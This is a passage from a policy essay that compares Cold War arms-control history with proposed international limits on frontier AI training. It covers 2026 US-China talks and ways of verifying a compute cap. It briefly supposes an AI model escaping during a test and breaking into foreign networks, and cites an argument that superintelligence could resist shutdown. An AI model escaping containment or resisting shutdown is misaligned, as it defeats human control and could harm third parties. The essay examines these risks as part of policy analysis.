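They also wanted to find out whether the bomb was possible, because defense planning depended on the answer. The advisers had already pointed out that nobody could settle the question without building and exploding one, so this was less cautious than it sounds compared with a demand to build it. On January 31, 1950, Truman ordered the Commission to determine whether the weapon was feasible (*Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 1950). In public he went further, directing work on "all forms of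 atomic weapons" to continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950).

The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used fusion nine months later. The Chiefs were therefore right that the weapon was within Soviet reach. Yet decades later the physicist Herbert York judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically correct. Truman never offered a joint pledge, so nobody can say whether the Soviet Union would have kept one.

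A proposal to stop short of superintelligence would face the same problem with feasibility studies. An official may only want to know whether such a system is possible, but the surest way to find out is to build it. A government could test a hydrogen bomb on a remote island and keep the rest in storage, whereas building a superintelligence even as an experiment could cause an accident.

### The 1963 test ban

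The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a ban on all nuclear tests. In a memorandum to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, they argued that the Soviet Union could conduct tests too small to detect and develop weapons that the United States would have denied itself. They later took a different view of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground.

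The Joint Chiefs of Staff at first disliked the limited test ban too. Their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) called it "militarily disadvantageous" and said that only overriding nonmilitary reasons could justify it. The Soviet Union was ahead in very large bombs, and the Chiefs thought it could cheat, for example by setting off an occasional explosion of up to 20 kilotons high above a remote part of the southern hemisphere.

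Less than four weeks later, they supported the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* sets out four conditions for accepting such a ban:

1. The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, an important lead that the treaty would stop the United States from overcoming.
2. Successful cheating must not seriously upset the military balance.
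3. The United States must be able to withdraw quickly.
4. If the treaty does not fully meet the first two conditions, it must bring adequate advantages elsewhere.

The treaty did not fully meet the first condition, because the United States could not catch up in very large bombs without testing in the atmosphere. The Chiefs relied on the fourth condition, hoping the treaty would deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China and discourage other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. They also thought the large bombs the United States already had were probably good enough.

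The Chiefs had also become less worried about Soviet cheating. In August they wrote that most secret tests in the atmosphere or under water would run a fairly high risk of detection, and that any progress the Soviet Union made this way would be a relatively minor factor. Soviet capabilities cannot have changed much in four weeks, but in that time American negotiators had reached an agreement in Moscow, and the Chiefs were now judging a treaty that their president wanted.

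In return for their support, they demanded four "safeguards": a vigorous program of underground tests, modern laboratories that could keep their scientists, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere, and better means of detecting violations. They worried most that "euphoria" over the treaty would make the West less willing to spend on defense. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Medalia 2009), a study for Congress, reports that President Kennedy promised Senate leaders in writing to meet these demands. His promise helped win over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

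The safeguards preserved most of what the military wanted. Medalia quotes a Pentagon official who said in 1971 that without underground tests, the military would have had much less effective missiles than its new Poseidon and Minuteman III. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, concludes that the treaty had a major benefit to public health because the superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere, but that it also helped them develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. American underground tests continued until Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992, after the Cold War had ended.

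### The 1972 treaty on missile defense

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited systems for shooting down incoming missiles. The United States was building one, Safeguard, to protect its missile fields, and the Soviet Union had one around Moscow. Poole's official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1969–1972* (2013), shows that the Chiefs resisted tight limits almost to the end of the negotiations.

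In mid-1971 Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed the chiefs' minimum terms in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Moorer)* (1971). Each side should be allowed four sites with up to 400 interceptors in total. A limit on offensive missiles should take effect at the same time, and both agreements should lapse if the two sides had not concluded a fuller agreement within two years. Moorer also wanted "an active program of hedges" in case the agreements failed.

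That August, officials discussed banning defenses based on future technologies. Moorer asked, "How can you ban something not yet invented?" He believed such a ban would be impossible to verify and would end funding for research. President Nixon accepted the Chiefs' position and told his negotiators to allow research and testing on future systems but not their deployment. The final treaty nevertheless banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Because it limited development, the treaty is a more useful precedent for frontier AI than a simple cap on numbers.

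The Chiefs got much less than they had asked for. The treaty allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors apiece and had no expiry date. The accompanying five-year agreement on offensive missiles started from 2,358 Soviet launchers and 1,710 American ones, although the Chiefs had wanted equal totals. Moorer accepted this because the United States led in bombers, in technology and in missiles that carry several warheads.

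Poole's account also shows how political leaders obtained the Chiefs' support. In March 1972 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the defense secretary that if Moorer could not get the Chiefs to agree, "maybe we shouldn't reappoint him". During the final talks in May, the Chiefs telephoned the White House to say that they would "acquiesce" in a compromise on submarines. When a White House aide asked for more supportive wording, they settled on "in accord". If today's generals publicly endorse restraint, they too may only be agreeing reluctantly.

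A week after Nixon signed the agreements, the Chiefs asked for three assurances: better intelligence to check Soviet compliance, modernization of American forces, and vigorous research. Van Cleave (1972), in *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, told the Senate that the Chiefs' support depended on money for the B-1 bomber and a new missile submarine. Van Cleave, a former Pentagon adviser to the American negotiators, opposed the agreements, but Poole's history confirms the bargain. The armed forces waited years for both weapons. The first of the new submarines became operational in 1981 and the first B-1 in 1986. The antiballistic missile treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

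In 1963 the Joint Chiefs accepted a treaty under which some cheating might go unnoticed, and in 1972 they accepted unequal numbers of missiles. In both cases they thought the forces they were keeping would be adequate. In WGBH's interview *SALT I Negotiations*, a speaker who took the Chiefs' side recalled that they had opposed only arms reductions that were "not equal and not verifiable", but these two decisions show that they were more flexible than that.

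### Locks on nuclear weapons

Armed forces did not welcome the permissive action link (PAL), which suggests that they do not always want more control over their weapons. A PAL is a coded lock, built into or attached to a nuclear weapon, that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. Higher command holds the code and sends it with the order to fire. The earliest PALs were three-digit mechanical combination locks. Later types use up to 12 digits, and some disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

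The idea arose from American weapons stationed with allies in Europe. Around 1960, an American inspection team found allied aircraft ready to take off with American nuclear bombs, guarded by a single young American sentry with a rifle. Members of Congress worried that an ally, a thief or a rogue officer could use such a weapon without the president's permission.

The Joint Chiefs resisted the locks. They argued that no single device could make a weapon both safer and readier to use, and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough already. Engineers first called the device a "prescribed" action link but changed the word to "permissive", partly to make it more acceptable to the military.

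In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for American forces. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for long-range missiles in the United States until a feasibility study was ready. During a crisis between two NATO members in 1974, the defense secretary learned that many battlefield weapons still had no locks. The armed forces finished installing them around 1976, roughly 14 years after Kennedy's order.

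Political leaders did not always know how little the locks restricted launches. McNamara had locks installed on the Minuteman missiles and believed that they kept the missiles under strict central control. In a 2004 article for CDI, a Washington defense research center, the former missile officer Bruce Blair wrote that the Air Force had set the combination to a row of zeros, which the launch crews knew. With that combination, the locks could neither delay an authorized launch nor prevent an unauthorized one. The Air Force has denied using such a code.

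Commanders want a nuclear weapon to work whenever they are ordered to fire it and never otherwise. A permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on the weapon, makes unauthorized use less likely, but it can also prevent authorized use if the code does not arrive or the lock fails. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave priority to weapons that would work. PALs also moved control from officers in the field to their superiors. The military eventually came to see an advantage in PALs because it could disperse locked weapons more freely in a crisis, which made them harder for an enemy to destroy.

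The comparable device for military AI would let higher command shut a system down remotely. Even officers who want AI they can control might resist it if they feared that an enemy could trigger it or that it would fail in battle. They might accept it more readily if it allowed them to use AI more widely, but wider use would offset some of the gain in safety.

### Organizational culture

The Chiefs opposed some limits much more strongly than others, and the political scientist Jeffrey Legro has studied why armed forces do this. His book *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) compares how Britain and Germany treated limits on submarines, bombing and poison gas in the Second World War.

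In the Second World War, the limits on submarines were the clearest but other limits lasted longer, which suggests that clear rules were not what restrained armed forces. In 1936, Britain and Germany had both accepted detailed rules that in most cases forbade a submarine to sink a merchant ship before its crew and passengers were safe. Germany abandoned these rules within months of the outbreak of war. No treaty specifically restricted bombing, yet the two countries largely avoided bombing each other's cities until 1940. Neither used gas against the other on the battlefield during the war.

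Legro found that organizational culture, meaning a service's established beliefs about how it should fight, explained this pattern better than either the strength of the rules or strategic advantage. The German navy considered submarine attacks on merchant shipping effective and pressed for fewer restrictions. The British navy was built around battleships and gave submarines a smaller role. Britain's air force had justified its existence as a separate service by its ability to bomb the enemy's homeland, and Britain moved first toward a wider bombing campaign. The German air force focused more on supporting armies. Neither country's army was very enthusiastic about gas, which did not fit the way it planned to fight.

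Culture matters partly because a service plans, trains and buys equipment for the methods it favors. When political leaders consider breaking a limit, they find some options ready while others barely exist. Fear of retaliation may also explain the restraint with gas, but the threat of retaliation did not prevent the bombing of cities. Legro's evidence comes from two countries in one war and concerns limits on using weapons that both sides already had.

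Legro's finding suggests that a service is less willing to accept limits on a weapon once it has built its identity around it. The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command may develop that kind of identity around autonomous weapons. An army that uses AI mainly to manage supplies would have less reason to resist limits on the most autonomous systems than a command whose purpose is to fight with them.

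### What carries over to AI

| Limit | Military's position | Its price | Was uncontrollability a reason? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hydrogen bomb (1949) | Opposed | None; it wanted the weapon | No; the advisers feared unlimited power and radioactivity | The United States built it |
| No tests in air, space or water (1963) | Opposed, then accepted | Underground tests, laboratories, readiness, detection | Not for the Chiefs, though fallout worried the public | Testing moved underground |
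| Two ABM sites each, and no mobile or space-based systems (1972) | Accepted, after seeking looser terms | Intelligence, modernization, research | No | Lasted until 2002 |
| Coded locks on nuclear weapons (from 1962) | Resisted, then accepted | None formally; locks allowed wider dispersal | Yes, for civilian leaders | Slow installation |
| Submarines, bombing and gas (1939–45) | Varied by service | None | Not the main reason | Only the limit on gas held |

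Military leaders did not propose the limit in any of these cases. Presidents negotiated the two treaties, and the Chiefs then said what they wanted in return. With AI, armed forces may be more likely to accept restraint in exchange for concessions, after political leaders have chosen it, than to propose it themselves.

Fear of losing control of a weapon did not lead the military to back any of these limits, so the history cannot show whether that fear would be enough. It would at least weaken the argument for the hydrogen bomb that won in 1949. The Joint Chiefs wanted the bomb because it might deter war and would give them an offensive weapon of unmatched power, and neither benefit is much use if commanders cannot control the weapon.

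The concessions that win military support for a limit could also defeat its purpose. The safeguards of 1963 let the military keep improving its weapons through underground tests. In return for accepting a cap on the size of AI training runs, it might demand unrestricted research on better algorithms, well-funded laboratories and enough chips to resume large runs at short notice. But better algorithms would produce more capable systems from runs below the cap, and the stockpiled chips would shorten the time it takes to break out of the agreement. The government could still end up with systems it cannot control.

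Unlike the hydrogen bomb, frontier AI also has a commercial market. Oppenheimer's committee knew of no nonmilitary use for the bomb, and a single government agency controlled the work, so the president could have stopped it with a written order. Companies build frontier AI for their own customers and investors, so they would have reason to fight a limit even if the military supported it.

Finally, outsiders can detect nuclear tests. Fermi and Rabi relied on this in 1949, and it made cheating easier to tolerate in 1963. Training an AI model produces no explosion or radioactive cloud. Cheating may also matter more with AI. The Chiefs accepted the test ban because they thought a few secret tests would make little difference to the military balance. If superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive advantage, as *The Manhattan Trap* assumes, a single successful violation could secure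 that advantage, and a treaty that merely made cheating difficult would fail the Chiefs' second condition. A limit set well below superintelligence would come closer to meeting it, because a violator would have to go much further before gaining the advantage.

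## Whether rival states could accept the same limits

### Limits that bind only one side

A security institution will rarely back a limit on development that only its own side must follow, because the rival could still build what the institution has given up. Officials who advise holding back will also get the blame if the rival pulls ahead. In the worked example, a state should hold back only if it was at least 93 percent sure that its rival would do the same, and a one-sided limit gives it no such assurance.

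Military support for limiting a superpower's frontier AI probably depends on whether the other superpower accepts the same limit and whether each can check the other's compliance. Not all restraint requires a rival's agreement. The reported pause in cryptography research did not depend on any promise from China, and a state may give up a system that it never expected to build.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

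Official AI safety talks between the United States and China had stopped for two years before the governments agreed to resume them, according to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which the Chinese military reprinted on its website, lists two results on AI: a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House announced the same two results but called the technology "SI".

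In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, but Xinhua's summary does not link it to AI.

On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

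Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told reporters they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China's official account, quoted by Thorbecke, calls for AI to be "always under human control". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure this, not that they had agreed to it. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

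The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first phrase would cover almost everything a military does with AI, but the second could leave out a drone that picks its own target in a minor clash. No written statement from the talks contains either version, and neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). By contrast, when Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included this in its written account.

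| 2026 | Content | Where it appears | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 26 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Both governments' written summaries | None |
| November, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters | Not specified |
| November 19 | AI "always under human control" | China's written account, as Xi's position | Not specified |
| November 20 | Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's television interview | Limit on use |

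None of this limits development. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. That week, the Commerce Department tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips.

The incident channel could still be useful. If an American model escaped during a test and broke into Chinese networks, Washington could warn Beijing before Chinese officers mistook the intrusion for a deliberate attack. But the channel would help only after someone had lost control of a model, and only if the government knew what had happened and was willing to admit it.

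### What Chinese institutions fear

Chinese officials have written about loss of control for several years. *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) traces the concern to a national safety framework from 2024 and a fuller version from 2025, which warned of AI that might "break loose". Thorbecke reports that version 3.0, released in September 2026, explicitly adds loss-of-control risks, though the earlier versions had already raised the subject. These frameworks are better evidence of official concern than a remark at a summit. However, the 2024 framework came from a cybersecurity standards committee, and such committees have little say over what the armed forces want.

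The Ministry of State Security, which runs China's civilian intelligence service and secret police, has different priorities. In September its head, Chen Yixin, published a list of six major risks from AI. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that the first risk on the list was a threat to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" from hostile people who use AI to spread rumors and stir up confrontation. Chen also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a large increase in AI's hacking ability.

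These fears are about people using AI against the Chinese Communist Party. The remedies are censorship and better defenses, perhaps including more capable Chinese models, and none requires China to limit what it builds. Cowhig (2026) observes in *2026*, a commentary on the ministry's warning, that China plans to advance on all AI fronts despite these concerns. Chen wants a comprehensive system of risk controls so that the technology can develop in a healthy and orderly way, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

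Officials who fear for the Party's power could nevertheless come to fear AI itself. Thorbecke argues that the Party is so intent on control that it has little reason to tolerate autonomous machines that might threaten that control. An AI system that no one can correct is a rival to the Party even if no foreigner is behind it. But the same motive gives the Party a reason to want powerful AI that it alone controls. Its officials would support a limit on development only if they doubted that Chinese engineers could build such a system, and Chen's published warnings, as Martin reports them, do not include that doubt.

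Chinese military writers share the American interest in controllability. The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Party rather than the state, and its basic principle is that the Party commands the gun. A weapon with its own objectives would violate that principle. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, Sam Bresnick of CSET found defense experts who questioned whether AI systems were trustworthy enough for war and worried that the systems could escalate a crisis. These experts mostly treat the faults as obstacles to overcome, much as the Pentagon does. China's representatives at the United Nations have also urged caution with military AI, to avoid miscalculation and arms races, but their argument covers only how armed forces use AI and leaves civilian laboratories free to train larger models.

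Suspicion of American motives may be a bigger obstacle than indifference to the risk. Before the September summit, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering". Some Americans suspect China in the same way. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) treats Chinese diplomacy on AI as a challenge to the American position.

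China's suspicion is understandable, because a freeze at the current level would preserve an American lead. A cap well below what both countries have reached would treat them more equally. Even then, the country with better models and more chips would keep its advantage, and Chinese negotiators would probably ask for something in return, such as looser export controls. American agencies would find that hard to accept, since many regard those controls as their main way to slow China.

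Chinese companies have started to do some of the work that a shared limit would require. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, which found that developers had published safety reports for only 3.6 percent, or about 31. But in autumn 2026 Tencent published an 81-page report that included outside evaluations, and DeepSeek paid outsiders to examine whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro system. Companies used to outside testers would find it easier to accept inspectors.

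### Britain and the middle powers

Britain's security establishment has come closer to naming loss of control of AI as its own concern. In his annual speech in October 2025, Ken McCallum, the director general of the domestic intelligence agency MI5, said his service had to consider future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight and control. He said he was not predicting a Hollywood scenario and was broadly optimistic about technology, but thought it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. This is stronger evidence than most statements by American officials because a serving intelligence chief publicly counted the danger as part of his agency's job, though he did not propose limits on what companies may build.

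Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, wants Britain to prohibit the development of superintelligence on its soil and then build a coalition for a global ban. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defense institute RUSI, he argues that a nuclear weapon is "an instrument rather than an agent", whereas superintelligence could copy itself, improve itself and resist being shut down. He thinks no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. The commentary gives only his own opinion, and he wrote it as he was retiring from the House of Lords, when he no longer had a defense budget to protect.

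Britain would give up less under a national ban than the United States would, since it is not competing to be the leading AI power. The ban would still affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and could move its most advanced work abroad. It would not protect Britain from a system built in California or Shenzhen, so the ban's value depends on the second step.

Canadian officials have discussed a similar idea. In March 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a one-day workshop with about 30 participants, including security and intelligence officials. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report a recommendation from the workshop to prevent anyone from developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. The recommendation does not necessarily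 represent the views of every participant or of the Canadian government. Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that the workshop's recommendations will work only if other countries cooperate, above all those that host the leading companies. If those countries refuse for now, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want other governments to prepare agreements that the leading powers could join later.

### How a cap on training could be verified

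The most detailed proposal for a shared limit is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It envisages a coalition led by the United States and China, and it sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

- Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4.
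- They would also ban more than 10²³ operations of post-training, which refines a model after its main training.
- Developers would have to declare smaller runs, starting at 10²² operations, and accept monitoring.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

Existing models could stay in use.

Verification would start with declarations. Each government would list its large clusters, their locations and the number of chips in each, and the other side would compare the list with sales and production records. This comparison would catch careless omissions, and the declaration would create a record that later evidence could contradict, but it would not reveal anything a government deliberately left out. A complete list would also show the rival what to target if it ever decided on sabotage or war, so a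 defense ministry would hesitate to hand it over.

Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, where they could count chips, check serial numbers and seals, and look for connections to other buildings. MIRI's draft also provides for inspections of suspicious undeclared sites. Inspectors can find missing or extra chips, but they cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. They would also see commercial secrets, such as how a company arranges its hardware. Military data centers would be the hardest case, because each side would want to inspect the other's while keeping inspectors out of its own.

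The parties would have to monitor what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally store a record of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep a log of its training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of it and check the results against the chips' records. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If an illegal run used 5 percent of a facility's chips, 60 chips chosen at random would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). A cruder approach would remove the fast connections between groups of chips, so that they could still run models for users but could not easily train a large model together.

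Chip monitoring misses chips outside the system and could fail if a government learned to tamper with it. It also risks exposing the most secrets, since a badly designed monitor could leak the model itself or the military work the model was doing. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied including. Neither government would be likely to accept monitors built by the other alone, so the two would probably have to design the equipment together and let each other take samples apart. Harris and Harris think secure devices of this kind are years away.

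Intelligence agencies would look for what the other methods miss. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists several methods that need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, including satellite images, energy monitoring, and customs and financial data. Agencies could use these to direct inspectors to a suspicious building. They could also recruit insiders, who may be the only source of warning about secret research. But an agency that accuses a rival may have to reveal how it knows. Rivals might also suspect inspectors of spying, with some reason, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq for its own purposes.

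Verifying a treaty would give national security agencies an important job, which might make the treaty more attractive to them. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which they promised not to interfere with each other's means of checking compliance, such as satellites.

### Whether cheating would defeat the agreement

There are good historical reasons to doubt that rival states would keep to the same limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret program to make them. That convention had no inspections, but even detecting a violation may not be enough. American intelligence caught Russia with a missile banned by the treaty on medium-range missiles, but Russia kept it, so the treaty collapsed in 2019. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot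 slow the AI race* (2026) presents a more modest alternative: the United States could pursue AI safety for its own security, without trusting China or slowing its own work.

AI chips are also easier to hide than missiles. The table shows how long hidden H100s would take to reach MIRI's cap and to reach 10²⁷ operations, an illustrative estimate of what a dangerous system might need. It assumes each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

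| Hidden H100 chips | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

A government could hide a thousand chips in an ordinary industrial building and break the cap within a month. It could also link 100 undeclared clusters of 16 chips each and reach the cap in about 18 days, if training across many sites were as efficient as training at one. But breaking the cap would not by itself produce a dangerous system. Producing one within a year would take close to 100,000 chips and a power supply that satellites and energy records would have a good chance of revealing. This argument is the best answer to the sceptics, and it resembles the Joint Chiefs' 1963 reasoning about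 secret nuclear tests.

This answer weakens as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, the thousand hidden chips would do the equivalent of 10²⁷ operations in about six years instead of 79. For this reason, MIRI's draft would also ban research that moves toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. That ban would be much harder to verify than the cap, because a few dozen researchers don't need a large building and can store their work on a memory stick. Security agencies might also resist it more than the cap, because they would want better algorithms in reserve if the treaty failed.

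Imperfect verification can still change the decision. Suppose American officials start out 70 percent sure that China will comply. If their methods would catch a violation 82 percent of the time and they find nothing, their confidence should rise to 93 percent (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.18)), which is enough for restraint in the worked example. If they start out only 50 percent sure, they need methods that would catch about 92 percent of violations to reach the same confidence. A rival that expects to be caught is also less likely to cheat.

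Supporters of verification therefore want to combine several methods. If declarations, routine inspections, chip monitoring and intelligence each independently caught half of all violations, together they would catch 94 percent. But a secret site full of chips that never entered the official count would evade the first three, leaving only intelligence, with a 50 percent chance of finding it. More methods also produce more false alarms. If each of the four raised a false alarm in 5 percent of years, there would be one about every five years, and a frightened government might respond by resuming its own training or sabotaging the other side's.

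The outcome thus depends heavily on how well each country can trace existing chips and new ones as they are made. This will become harder for American agencies as China makes more of its own chips. The two governments could start testing inspection methods and monitoring equipment before they agreed on any cap. The new AI dialogue would be a natural place to do this, but neither government has announced any such work.
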